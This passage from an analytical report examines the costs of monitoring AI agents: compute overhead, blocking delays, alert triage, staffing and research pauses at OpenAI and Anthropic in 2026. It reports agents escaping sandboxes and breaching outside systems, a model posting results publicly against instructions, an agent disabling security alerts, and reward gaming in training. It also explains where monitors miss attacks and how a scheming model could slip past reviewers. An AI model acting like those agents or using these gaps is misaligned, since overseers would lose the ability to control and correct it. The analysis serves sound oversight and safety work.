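The first half-point of computing makes the largest difference because it raises the catch rate above zero. Going from a 5% sample to 20% adds another 1.6 points and cuts the chance of a success by about three-quarters. Further increases use more computing for a smaller reduction.

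The table's figures are for an agent that keeps trying, with each attempt equally likely to enter the sample. With the 5% sample, an agent that makes a single well-chosen attempt would have only a 4% chance of being caught. Random review therefore protects much better against persistent misbehaviour, such as a habit of cheating on tests, than against one irreversible act.

For a control safety case, the average overhead is less informative than the catch rate it achieves on the type of task where the probe performs worst. Two companies could report an overhead of 3%, with one using it to review a random sample and the other to run a slightly better reviewer on flagged cases. Only the first would have any protection against an attack that its probes missed.

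### Filters against misuse

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use probes that need little compute, followed by a model that needs more, but they do so to stop people from misusing their models. Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a research roundup on LessWrong, compares papers from the two companies and concludes that activation probes have become a practical part of the safeguards on deployed models.

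Anthropic's probes read activity from all of the model's layers, and its classifiers evaluate the user's request and the model's answer together. Google DeepMind's probe reads one middle layer and monitors only the input. By the arithmetic above, reading every layer instead of one multiplies the computing a simple probe needs by the number of layers, but this is still tiny compared with the model's own computing. The larger difference in computing between the two designs is likely to come from how much text the second-stage model processes, because a filter limited to inputs skips the answers, which can be much longer than the questions.

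The systems also address different dangers. Anthropic applies its probes to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and reports strong results in red-team tests. Google DeepMind targets offensive hacking, which the roundup describes as a harder problem. Existing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tested. Low overhead on one problem does not show that the same design would work as well on the other.

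Misuse filters can be cheap partly because they pass on so little. Suppose a probe costs 0.1% and flags 1% of ordinary customer traffic, and a second model costs 25% of the inference it reads. The formula gives:

0.1% + (1% × 25%) = 0.35%

These numbers are also invented, but they show why a low flag rate matters. The second model here uses two and a half times as much computing each time it runs as the reviewer in the earlier example, yet the overhead is about an eighth as large.

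A monitor for misalignment would struggle to match that flag rate without missing more cases. A misuse filter can often judge a single exchange, because a request for help with a nerve agent is alarming in almost any context. But the same command from an agent, such as deleting a database, can be routine if an engineer asked for it and sabotage if nobody did. A reviewer therefore has to read the instructions and the preceding steps, and sometimes check records outside the conversation, as OpenAI's final layer does.

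The computing used by an input-only filter is an even poorer guide to how much is needed to monitor an agent. When a person tries to misuse a model, the harmful intent is usually in the request. But a misaligned agent could receive an innocent request and decide to do something else, so the monitor has to read the agent's output, which may account for most of the computing in a long task.

The two kinds of probe also face different threats. A customer can rephrase a request but cannot retrain the model to change its internal activity. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to behave badly in ways that its probes no longer recognise. According to the roundup, neither company's paper addresses this problem. If it occurred, a company would have to retrain its probes or review more unflagged activity, and the low overhead measured in the original tests would no longer apply.

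Probes for reward hacking are a closer comparison. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing what the developer wanted, for instance by finding the answer key instead of solving the problem. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour, and describes probes that use the signal to detect it efficiently and in real time. This makes it more plausible that first-stage screening for one kind of misalignment could need little computing. But developers can collect many examples of reward hacking because it is common in training. They have far fewer examples of a model secretly trying to steal its own weights, so a probe for that would have to rely more on simulated cases.

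### The computing that tests require

OpenAI's 20% figure appears to cover running the monitors on live work. The company also has to test the monitors, which it does with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, according to Diario TI. It uses more computing when its models attack its own research environment. A control safety case depends on the results of such tests, so the computing they use should be counted in the control tax along with the monitoring overhead.

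The amount of computing needed for testing depends mainly on how much risk the company will tolerate. The earlier red-team test had 3,000 trials, for a deployment of a million tasks. If each trial used ten times as much computing as an ordinary task, because the attacker has to plan and search for weaknesses, the test would add 3% to the deployment's computing. Repeating it after each of four updates would add another 12%, several times the 2.7% overhead of the staged monitor in the example.

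Replaying old transcripts takes much less computing because the agent does not have to run again. Even a full review of all 3,000 transcripts, at the 12% rate above, would use about as much computing as 3,600 ordinary tasks, compared with 30,000 for running the attacks again. Replay is therefore a sensible way to check a change to a monitor. It cannot replace a new red-team test after a change to the agent, because the recordings contain only the old agent's attacks.

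For a disaster with a tolerated risk of one in ten million, the earlier calculation required about 150 million trials without a failure. Even if each trial used no more computing than an ordinary task, the test would use 150 times as much computing as the deployment. Monitors that use less computing would barely change that total. To reduce it, a company would need other evidence that an attack could not cause the disaster, such as physical limits on what the agent can reach.

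## How much delay does monitoring add?

The delay depends on whether the agent has to wait for the monitor. Under blocking monitoring, a check must finish before the agent's action takes effect. After-the-fact monitoring runs while the agent works or once it has finished, so it adds no waiting, but a harmful action can take effect before the check finishes.

### Calculating the wait

Suppose an agent takes 400 actions in a two-hour task, and each action waits two seconds for a check. These numbers are invented. The checks add 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes, to a task of 7,200 seconds:

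(400 × 2) / 7,200 ≈ 11%

The percentage delay depends on how fast the agent works. If a faster model finished the same 400 actions in one hour, the same checks would add 22% to that time. A check that seems short today could therefore slow down a faster agent considerably.

The simplest way to reduce the wait is to check only the actions that could do serious damage. In an example from OpenAI described below, 7.2% of a coding agent's actions went to a reviewer. At that rate, the invented task would need about 29 checks, which would add 58 seconds.

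A company can also run checks in parallel, which cuts the wait for three two-second checks from six seconds to two. The agent can also do other work during a check if that work doesn't depend on the pending action. This is often impossible in coding, where the next step depends on what the last command returned.

| Arrangement | Added wait | Share of a two-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| One check on every action | 800 seconds | 11% |
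| Three checks on every action, one after another | 2,400 seconds | 33% |
| Three checks on every action, side by side | 800 seconds | 11% |
| One check on every action, half of them during other work | 400 seconds | 5.6% |
| One check on 7.2% of actions | 58 seconds | 0.8% |

The average delay can be short even when some checks are very slow. If 396 checks take one second and four take 101 seconds, the average is two seconds, but the agent stalls four times for more than a minute and a half. Even rare stalls affect most long tasks. If one check in 100 is slow, a task with 400 checks has a 98% chance of at least one slow check (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98). Running monitors in parallel makes stalls more common, because the agent waits for the slowest one. With three monitors that are each slow 1% of the time, about 3% of actions would stall.

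The longest waits occur when a check passes a case to a person. If one action in the task waited 20 minutes for approval, that wait would exceed the 800 seconds of automatic checking, but it would raise the average wait per action by only three seconds.

Delay can also weaken safeguards. OpenAI observes that users bypass defences that are slow, noisy or cumbersome. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, start in a mode that skips all approval requests. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules that approve certain commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command.

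### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI and Anthropic both run blocking checks on their coding agents, mainly to replace requests for the user's approval. In OpenAI's Codex, a second agent decides whether the first may act outside its sandbox. The feature's documentation, *Auto-review*, lists what triggers a check: commands that need extra permissions, network requests that the sandbox blocks, edits outside the permitted folders, some uses of outside tools, and visits to new websites. Anything the sandbox already allows runs without a check.

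The boundary therefore determines most of the delay. *Running Codex safely* reports that OpenAI, in its own use of Codex, lets the agent contact expected internet addresses freely and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The Auto-review documentation advises users who see too many routine checks to add narrow exceptions to the sandbox, such as one extra folder. A broad exception, such as allowing every Python command, would remove much of the boundary the reviewer is supposed to guard.

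*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280, and the automated reviewer checked the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. At these rates, a 400-action task would have about an 11% chance of stopping for a person. If a person had to approve every action the sandbox didn't allow, the same task would stop about 29 times.

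Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI tracks the added delay, but they give no figure for it. They acknowledge that an agent under Auto-review is somewhat slower than one with full access. The reviewer is GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting. More powerful models did better in their tests, so OpenAI may be able to catch more with a slower or more expensive check.

A check can also take too long to finish. Vaughan (2026), in *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts*, describes a version of the feature that refuses the action if the review times out. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex sends the agent a message that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. The slowest checks would therefore appear in the records as refusals and retries, and an average of only the completed checks would omit them.

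The published error rates come mostly from synthetic tests. Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted, such as unintended data transfers, and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a file or web page hijack the agent. It rejected at least one action in 96.1% of a harder set of complete sessions. It also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved.

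These results alone cannot support a control safety case. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against a scheming model, which could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where no check runs. The reviewer also doesn't see the agent's private chain of thought.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar division. File reads and searches never wait for the check. Edits inside the project folder also skip it, partly to avoid the delay and partly because the user can review them through version control. Most other actions wait for it, including shell commands, web requests and edits elsewhere on the computer.

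The check has two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word answer, and only the actions it flags wait for a second pass that reasons step by step. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. The second pass reduced that to 0.4%.

Anthropic's account doesn't give the delay in seconds, but the design would make some actions wait much longer than others. If the filter took half a second and the second pass took another ten, the average wait would be about 1.35 seconds, but roughly one action in 12 would wait more than ten seconds.

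The second pass also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter would have blocked. It raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft, and from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded the user's instructions. With so few real cases, the 95% range for the 17% figure is about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, the miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Of these, auto mode caught about half of the ones it had previously missed and missed about 2% of the ones it had previously caught.

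A stress test of auto mode, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, gave much worse results. The test used 128 scenarios, which produced 253 actions. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission and blocked about 20% of the acceptable ones. It missed about 70% of the unauthorised actions in the category it was meant to check, so some of its misses were in categories that skip the check. The scenarios deliberately varied the risk and scale of the task, and another Claude model graded the actions with human verification. The results are therefore hard to compare with Anthropic's 17%, but they show that exempting actions from the check to save time can let harmful ones through.

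Asking a person would take longer and might catch less. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do a coding exercise and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than usual. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

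Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with Auto-review on prompt injection. None of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Differences between the models appear to explain most of the gap. Anthropic's latest models let through 0.09% of attacks with no check, while Sol let through 19.03% with full access. Auto-review prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Sol. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test, so its current rate may differ.

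Both products usually respond to a dangerous action by blocking it and letting the agent continue. Claude Code stops and waits for a person after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten within its last 50 reviews. The earlier safety-case formula assumed instead that the first catch ended the deployment. If the agent could continue until the twentieth catch, the chance that at least one dangerous action succeeds would rise from 0.5% to about 9.5% at the same illustrative rates.

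### After-the-fact checks at OpenAI

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that reviewed its internal coding agents' sessions after they ended and sent the more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes. A harmful action early in a two-hour session could go unreviewed for most of the session. Diario TI reports that until late July the check ran only when the agent handed control back to the user, so a harmful action could go unreviewed for longer in a longer session.

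In August OpenAI set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to confirm that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reports both limits.

The full exposure window can be longer than these two half-hours, because the first starts only when the system notices something. The window has four parts:

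| Part of the exposure window | Limit or target |
|---|---|
| From the harmful action to the next check | 30 minutes, once OpenAI completes its move to regular checks |
| From the first sign of concern to an alert | 30 minutes |
| From the alert to a decision by staff | 30 minutes |
| From the decision to the end of model output | 35 seconds |

The last figure is for Control Room. Raj says the 35 seconds come from a cache that handles the large number of requests, and that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Control Room stops the model's output, so a program the agent has already started might keep running.

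If every part took the longest time allowed, the exposure window would last about an hour and a half. The agent in the invented task acts every 18 seconds, so it could take about 300 actions in that time, or 200 in an hour. If all 200 were attempts at harm, the earlier formula for a slow shutdown gives about a 19% chance that at least one would succeed. Ten copies of the agent could make 2,000 attempts in an hour, which would raise the chance to about 87%.

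High-priority security alerts typically reach OpenAI's staff within 15 minutes, according to NDTV Profit, and some critical alerts can pause a workload automatically. But the delay depends on which work the agent is doing. Diario TI reports that in late October only alerts from frontier training could wake a member of staff at any hour. Alerts from most other work reached people only during office hours, so one raised at 6 p.m. on a Friday might wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday.

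OpenAI had switched off these urgent alerts for its internal Codex traffic because false alarms made constant alerting impractical. This is a serious gap for a control argument, since the 2025 sketch concerns this kind of internal deployment. OpenAI was still developing a safeguard that would pause an activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

Alerts can also fail for more ordinary reasons. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that disabled security alerts after misinterpreting a user's instruction. A company that relies on after-the-fact monitoring also needs to detect when alerts stop arriving.

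OpenAI's monitor can pause a conversation for some outside customers and ask the user to review it. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI's staff do not routinely review these cases, so the exposure window depends partly on how quickly the customer responds.

### A live detection and a replay

The best evidence of the system's speed in real use comes from a training run in September, when a model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Business Today reports that the team could investigate while the run continued.

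The 18 minutes ended when someone started looking at the case, but the exposure window stayed open until someone cut off the model's access. The monitors caught this breach, but one case doesn't show how often they would catch others.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the July attack on Hugging Face. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. Even if staff had taken another half-hour to decide, they would have had over 29 hours to stop the attack.

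However, OpenAI ran the replay itself, after it strengthened the monitors in response to the incident. According to Diario TI, nobody has published an independent validation. The replay tested whether the new monitors would raise an alert, but not whether staff would have understood it and stopped every agent. The 30 hours also depend on how long this attack took. A faster group of agents might have reached Hugging Face before anyone read the alert.

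### Which harms can wait an hour?

An hour's delay is acceptable if the company can still undo the harm afterwards, or if the harm takes much longer than an hour to complete. For example, if an agent inserts a flaw into code that the company will not release until the next day, an after-the-fact monitor has time to find it, provided the release waits for the review. Review of deliberately poor research can also usually wait, because the company can repeat an experiment. If a model learns to cheat during training, the company can return to an earlier checkpoint.

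After-the-fact monitoring has two advantages in these cases. NDTV Profit notes that OpenAI's training doesn't have to wait for each investigation to finish. OpenAI also says that blocking safeguards limit what it can learn about how a model would behave without them, so letting the agent continue in a well-contained environment can produce better evidence for a safety case.

A monitor can also follow a session in progress without delaying every action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the whole sequence of an agent's actions and can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI added it after finding that steps that each looked acceptable could together lead to a result nobody would have approved. Such a monitor suits harms that develop slowly and that a check on single actions might miss.

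Some harms are complete almost as soon as they begin. An agent can send out a password or a page of confidential code in less than a second, and shutting the agent down afterwards will not retrieve it. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, a model posted its results on a public website against instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The disclosure did little damage, but confidential material would have been just as hard to recall.

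An AI system also needs a blocking check before it deletes data without a backup, transfers money that the company cannot recover or moves machinery near people. The same applies to switching off a monitor or its logs, because that could extend the exposure window indefinitely. Even an hour of exposure can be too long for an ordinary business system, as Knight Capital's faulty software release showed.

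A company can sometimes slow a harm down enough for after-the-fact monitoring to work. An agent could copy out one terabyte of model weights in about 13 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits per second, but it would need about 22 hours if the company limited the connection to 100 megabits per second. The limit wouldn't protect a password, which is small enough to copy almost instantly at either speed. Backups have a similar effect on deletion, because the company can restore the lost data.

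For a single irreversible act, the blocking check's miss rate matters more than its delay. Even if auto mode's 7% miss rate on synthetic attacks held in real use, about one in 14 such attempts would get past the check. If that is too many, the company needs to remove the agent's ability to perform the act, as OpenAI does for some harms by keeping frontier training off the live internet.

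## What does monitoring cost in staff time, engineering and lost research time?

People still have to judge the alerts that automated monitors cannot settle. When serious harm is rare, nearly all of those alerts are false, even if the monitor is very accurate.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents run ten million sessions a month, and ten of those sessions contain something serious. The monitor raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless sessions. These numbers are invented. The false alarms alone come to:

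9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 a month

If the monitor also catches all ten serious cases, about one alert in 1,000 is real. Reviewing the alerts at ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours a month, the work of ten full-time reviewers. Each reviewer would read about 1,000 alerts and find, on average, one serious case.

Almost all the alerts are false because serious cases are rare. If 10,000 sessions were serious instead of ten, the same monitor would produce about one real alert for every false one. Improving the agent's behaviour therefore does little to reduce the reviewers' work. If the number of serious cases fell from ten to five, reviewers would still have about 10,000 alerts to read, and only one in 2,000 would be real.

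The number of reviewers depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Alerts a month | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1 |

A company can usually lower the rate by making the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor will then miss more serious cases.

Ten reviewers would also have no time to spare. Alerts would arrive at about 14 an hour, day and night, and keep 2.3 people busy on average. Having three people on duty at all times would take about 13 full-time staff, who would still fall behind when many alerts came at once.

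Reviewers who dismiss hundreds of false alarms may start to expect them. Anthropic had a related problem with its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which it trains its models. A person had to judge every environment that the automated monitors flagged, and by spring 2026 flaws were appearing faster than the company could filter or fix them. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic does not blame fatigue for these mistakes, but it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Stricter criteria take longer to apply, and if they raised the time per alert in the example from ten minutes to 15, the company in that example would need 15 reviewers.

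False alarms also interrupt people who are not involved in monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the model's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work that does not appear related to cybersecurity. For customers whose own software calls the model, a flagged task stops, with no chance to review the action and continue.

In its test environments, Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks attempts to break out, ends the task and alerts a person. A monitor that ends tasks needs an extremely low false-alarm rate, because a long task gives it many chances to be wrong. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per action, it would wrongly end about a third of 400-action tasks (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33). Reducing that to 0.4% of tasks would require a rate of 0.001% per action.

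### What automated investigation saves

An AI investigator can examine the alerts before people do. If it closes 95% of the false alarms and forwards nine of the ten serious cases, reviewers receive about 509 alerts a month, of which one in 57 is a serious case. Reviewing them takes 85 hours, or half of one person's time. This saves the company nearly 1,600 hours of review time a month.

The investigator can also lose a real case that the monitor caught. The share of serious cases that staff eventually recognise is the product of three rates:

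monitor's catch rate × investigator's pass rate × reviewers' recognition rate

If these rates are 80%, 90% and 95%, staff recognise about 68% of serious cases. Without the investigator, they would recognise 76% if reviewers stayed as accurate while reading 20 times as many alerts. The heavier load would probably make reviewers less accurate, and if their recognition rate fell from 95% to below about 86%, the company would catch more serious cases with the investigator than without it.

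The investigator relies partly on the agent's account of its work, so one kind of plausible excuse might mislead the investigator every time, regardless of its average pass rate. AI investigators make serious mistakes, as Greenblatt found when agents helped him examine the Hugging Face attack.

A company can test its investigator by planting serious cases among the alerts. If the investigator escalates 90 out of 100 planted cases, the 95% confidence interval for its escalation rate is about 82% to 95%. Rereading a random sample of closed alerts is a much weaker check. A 2% sample would take about 32 hours a month, and if the investigator had wrongly closed one serious case, the sample would have only a 2% chance of including it.

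### OpenAI's March figures

OpenAI's internal coding agents produced far fewer alerts than the invented example. In March 2026, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI said it had run its monitor for five months on tens of millions of coding sessions. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from internal red-teaming.

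If "tens of millions" of sessions means 30 million, OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, or one per 30,000 sessions. The hypothetical monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would have raised 30,000 alerts on the same sessions. OpenAI's monitor averaged about 200 alerts a month, which would take 33 hours to review at ten minutes each. If half came from tests, about 100 a month came from ordinary work.

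But ten minutes may be far too short, because OpenAI sent these cases to its Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response teams, whose investigations could take much longer than a first look at an alert. At four hours per case, 200 cases would occupy about five people full time. The total also excludes any sessions that the monitor rated lower, so it is not a false-alarm rate for the whole system.

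A small number of alerts is reassuring only if the monitor missed little. OpenAI said the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others. But employees can report only what they notice, so this comparison provides little evidence about misbehaviour that an agent conceals well. The absence of top-severity alerts has the same limitation. By the rule of three, finding no such cases in 30 million sessions would put the upper bound on their frequency at one in ten million only if the monitor would have recognised every case.

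The invented example helps explain why OpenAI later switched off urgent alerts for its internal Codex traffic. Even after automated investigation, 509 alerts a month would mean five or six every eight-hour night, and a company can wake its staff for only a small fraction of them.

### The engineering work

A monitor needs a record of what the agent read, wrote and did, and investigators need other records, such as network logs, to check that record against. Storing the text is cheap. If each of the ten million sessions produced 100,000 tokens at about four bytes each, a month of transcripts would take up four terabytes, which fits on one hard disk. It is harder to collect complete records from every workload in a form the monitor can use. OpenAI said in August that it was still improving its ability to collect and monitor security logs.

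Staff have to keep extending monitoring because researchers keep starting new kinds of jobs. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for evaluations in general it had only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. After the July incidents, it extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

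Outside testers have to do some of the work. Anthropic now asks organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to check the sandbox before every evaluation and have the model try to escape from it under close human supervision. They must also monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the test. A small testing organisation has to do all this even if it has only one contract.

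Isolating workloads is containment work, but it often requires the same engineers as monitoring. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI required stronger sandboxes for code that models write, removed vulnerable services shared by several workloads, and reduced permanent access rights. It also redesigned its networks so that breaking into one workload does not give an agent internet access.

Engineers then had to decide whether each workload could safely resume. On 18 August, a significant number of OpenAI's workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments, and the company was moving safety and alignment research first. OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it was referring to securing research environments. For monitoring, it reported only the computing overhead.

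Urgent alerts also require staff who can respond at any hour. OpenAI's most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs, so three teams would need about 13 people just to cover the shifts. Letting staff sleep or do other work while on call costs less, but whoever answers must understand the workload well enough to decide within half an hour whether to stop it.

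When safeguards fail, they create more work. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, though they could not know the total. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

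### Who may read the transcripts?

A full transcript can contain confidential code, passwords, employees' messages and customers' documents. Storing every transcript in one place gives thieves a valuable target. It also lets the monitoring staff, and any AI investigator working for them, see material that few others in the company can.

Investigators want permanent records, like the one that let OpenAI replay the July attack, but employees and customers may want the company to delete their data quickly. Hiding private details from reviewers would help protect privacy, but it could also remove the context they need to tell sabotage from a routine command.

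Customers with the strictest privacy requirements may use Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not keep their content. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes a possible compromise called Private Safety Processing, which the company previewed in August. It gives OpenAI's safety systems more context to spot patterns of serious abuse, while the content can stay on infrastructure the customer controls or in storage encrypted with keys the customer manages.

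This arrangement is designed to catch abuse by users. It might also allow automated monitoring of a customer's agents, but someone would still have to read the transcript when an alert needs human judgement. If OpenAI's staff cannot read it, the customer has to supply the reviewers.

### The interruptions of 2026

Lost research time was the most visible cost of safety work in 2026, and monitoring accounted for only part of it:

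| Date | Interruption | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discards three days of training | Alignment |
| April, for about a month | Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments | Alignment |
| April to early summer | Anthropic reassigns about 150 product engineers | Security |
| From 20 July | OpenAI stops research jobs that could run code or reach the internet | Containment |
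| Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Containment, monitoring and alignment |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI holds back its largest reinforcement-learning run | Containment, monitoring and alignment |
| Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August | Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments | Monitoring and containment |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its frontier models | Mostly containment |

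Anthropic's first interruptions came before the summer's incidents. In February it went back to an earlier checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. During the April freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of its training environments and reinstated those environments only after fixing them. The freeze also helped protect future monitoring, because Anthropic had discovered that some runs were accidentally training on the model's chain of thought.

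The engineers' reassignment was also under way before July. Anthropic says the security effort began in early April and that most teams had met its goals by early summer, although Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the reassignment alongside the company's response to the incidents. Product teams paused most new features, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security.

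If all 150 engineers stayed for two or three months, they contributed 300 to 450 months of work, enough to staff the ten-person review team in the example for two and a half to nearly four years. But most of the results Anthropic lists are security improvements, such as reducing access to model weights and blocking outgoing network traffic by default. Only one, better visibility into activity on its machines, is clearly monitoring.

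Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's summer interruption began on 20 July with an emergency shutdown of its training container service, which runs programs in separate compartments. The company had found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also halted frontier-model inference in its research clusters for jobs that could run code or use tools to reach the internet.

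The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Smaller-scale training and testing continued during the longer hold on the largest run, and customer products were unaffected. Two weeks of paused training therefore did not necessarily mean two weeks of lost computing. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments when the largest run restarted on 28 August.

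OpenAI used the summer pause to harden its infrastructure, expand its monitoring and strengthen its alignment training. It has not said how long each took, and knowing that might not be enough to tell how much delay monitoring caused, because the delay also depends on whether the jobs overlapped. Suppose the monitoring work takes four days, the alignment training nine and the infrastructure work 14. If separate teams work at the same time, the pause lasts 14 days, and skipping the monitoring work would not shorten it. If the same engineers do one job after another, the pause lasts 27 days, and monitoring accounts for four of them.

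Monitoring delayed some of Anthropic's training. The company paused its higher-risk environments while it built a classifier to monitor them in real time, and modified the classifier so that training would not reward the model for evading it. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for an updated classifier. Anthropic told Axios that the pauses also gave it time to harden its sandboxes, so monitoring may not explain the whole delay.

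The September pause is different because the monitors had already worked. After they flagged the model's route to the internet, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning to strengthen containment, according to Diario TI. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI's red-team agents then exploited configuration mistakes and previously unknown flaws in open-source software to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet.

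OpenAI fixed the flaws, restricted its networks, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. An alert from the monitors led to the pause, but most of the repairs were to containment. Attributing all 11 days to monitoring would make it seem to take more research time whenever it found a real problem. Without the alert, OpenAI might have kept training for those 11 days with the same weaknesses.

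OpenAI wrote on 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It gave no figure, and it was arguing for shared standards that would put similar burdens on its competitors. Earlier that month, OpenAI had said that its safety cases and stricter evidence requirements slow its releases, and that it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its standards. Any of its safeguards could cause such delays.

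Anthropic postponed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks but said it decided to do so independently of any safety incident, according to a TechCrunch report cited by the Greek technology site Infocom.

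## Is the protection worth its cost, and who pays?

A developer can choose how much of this cost to accept, because most safeguards can run at different strengths. Many monitors give each session a suspicion score and send sessions that score above a threshold to a reviewer. If the developer hires more reviewers, it can lower the threshold and catch attacks that look less suspicious. But each further reduction adds more harmless sessions per additional attack than the last, so each extra reviewer catches fewer attacks than the one before.

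In this invented example, a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a month and each review takes ten minutes. The last column uses the earlier formula s/(s + c), again assuming that 0.1% of attempts succeed and that the first catch ends the deployment.

| Share of sessions reviewed | Full-time reviewers | Catch rate | Chance of a success before the first catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 20% | 0.50% |
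| 0.5% | 0.5 | 40% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 1 | 50% | 0.20% |
| 5% | 5 | 70% | 0.14% |
| 20% | 20 | 85% | 0.12% |

Increasing review from a tenth of one reviewer's time to half cuts the risk in half, but going from five reviewers to 20 lowers it by less than a fifth. Even if the company caught every attempt that failed, the risk would stay at 0.1%, because the first attempt might succeed. To get below that, the company has to make attacks less likely to work, for instance by limiting what the agent can reach. Monitoring that blocks actions before they take effect would also help, but the table doesn't include it.

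Whether another reviewer is worth hiring depends on how likely the agent is to be hostile, a probability that control arguments leave out. Suppose a successful attack would cost $1 billion, the deployment lasts a year, and each reviewer costs $150,000. Going from one reviewer to five costs $600,000 and lowers the risk of a successful attack by about 0.057 percentage points, which is worth $570,000 if the agent is certain to attack. If the company puts the chance that the agent is hostile at 1%, the four extra reviewers are worth $5,700.

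Under the British test of gross disproportion, the company would probably have to hire the four reviewers in the first case but not in the second. A control safety case can show that safeguards are strong enough against a hostile agent, but not how much to spend on strengthening them. The company could instead set a risk limit in advance and look for the cheapest way to meet it, though someone would still have to decide how strict the limit should be.

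The 2025 control tax framework also uses the monitor's accuracy to link cost to assurance. Lim points out that the framework assumes the company can see every output and place monitors wherever it needs them.

### When the user does not own the model

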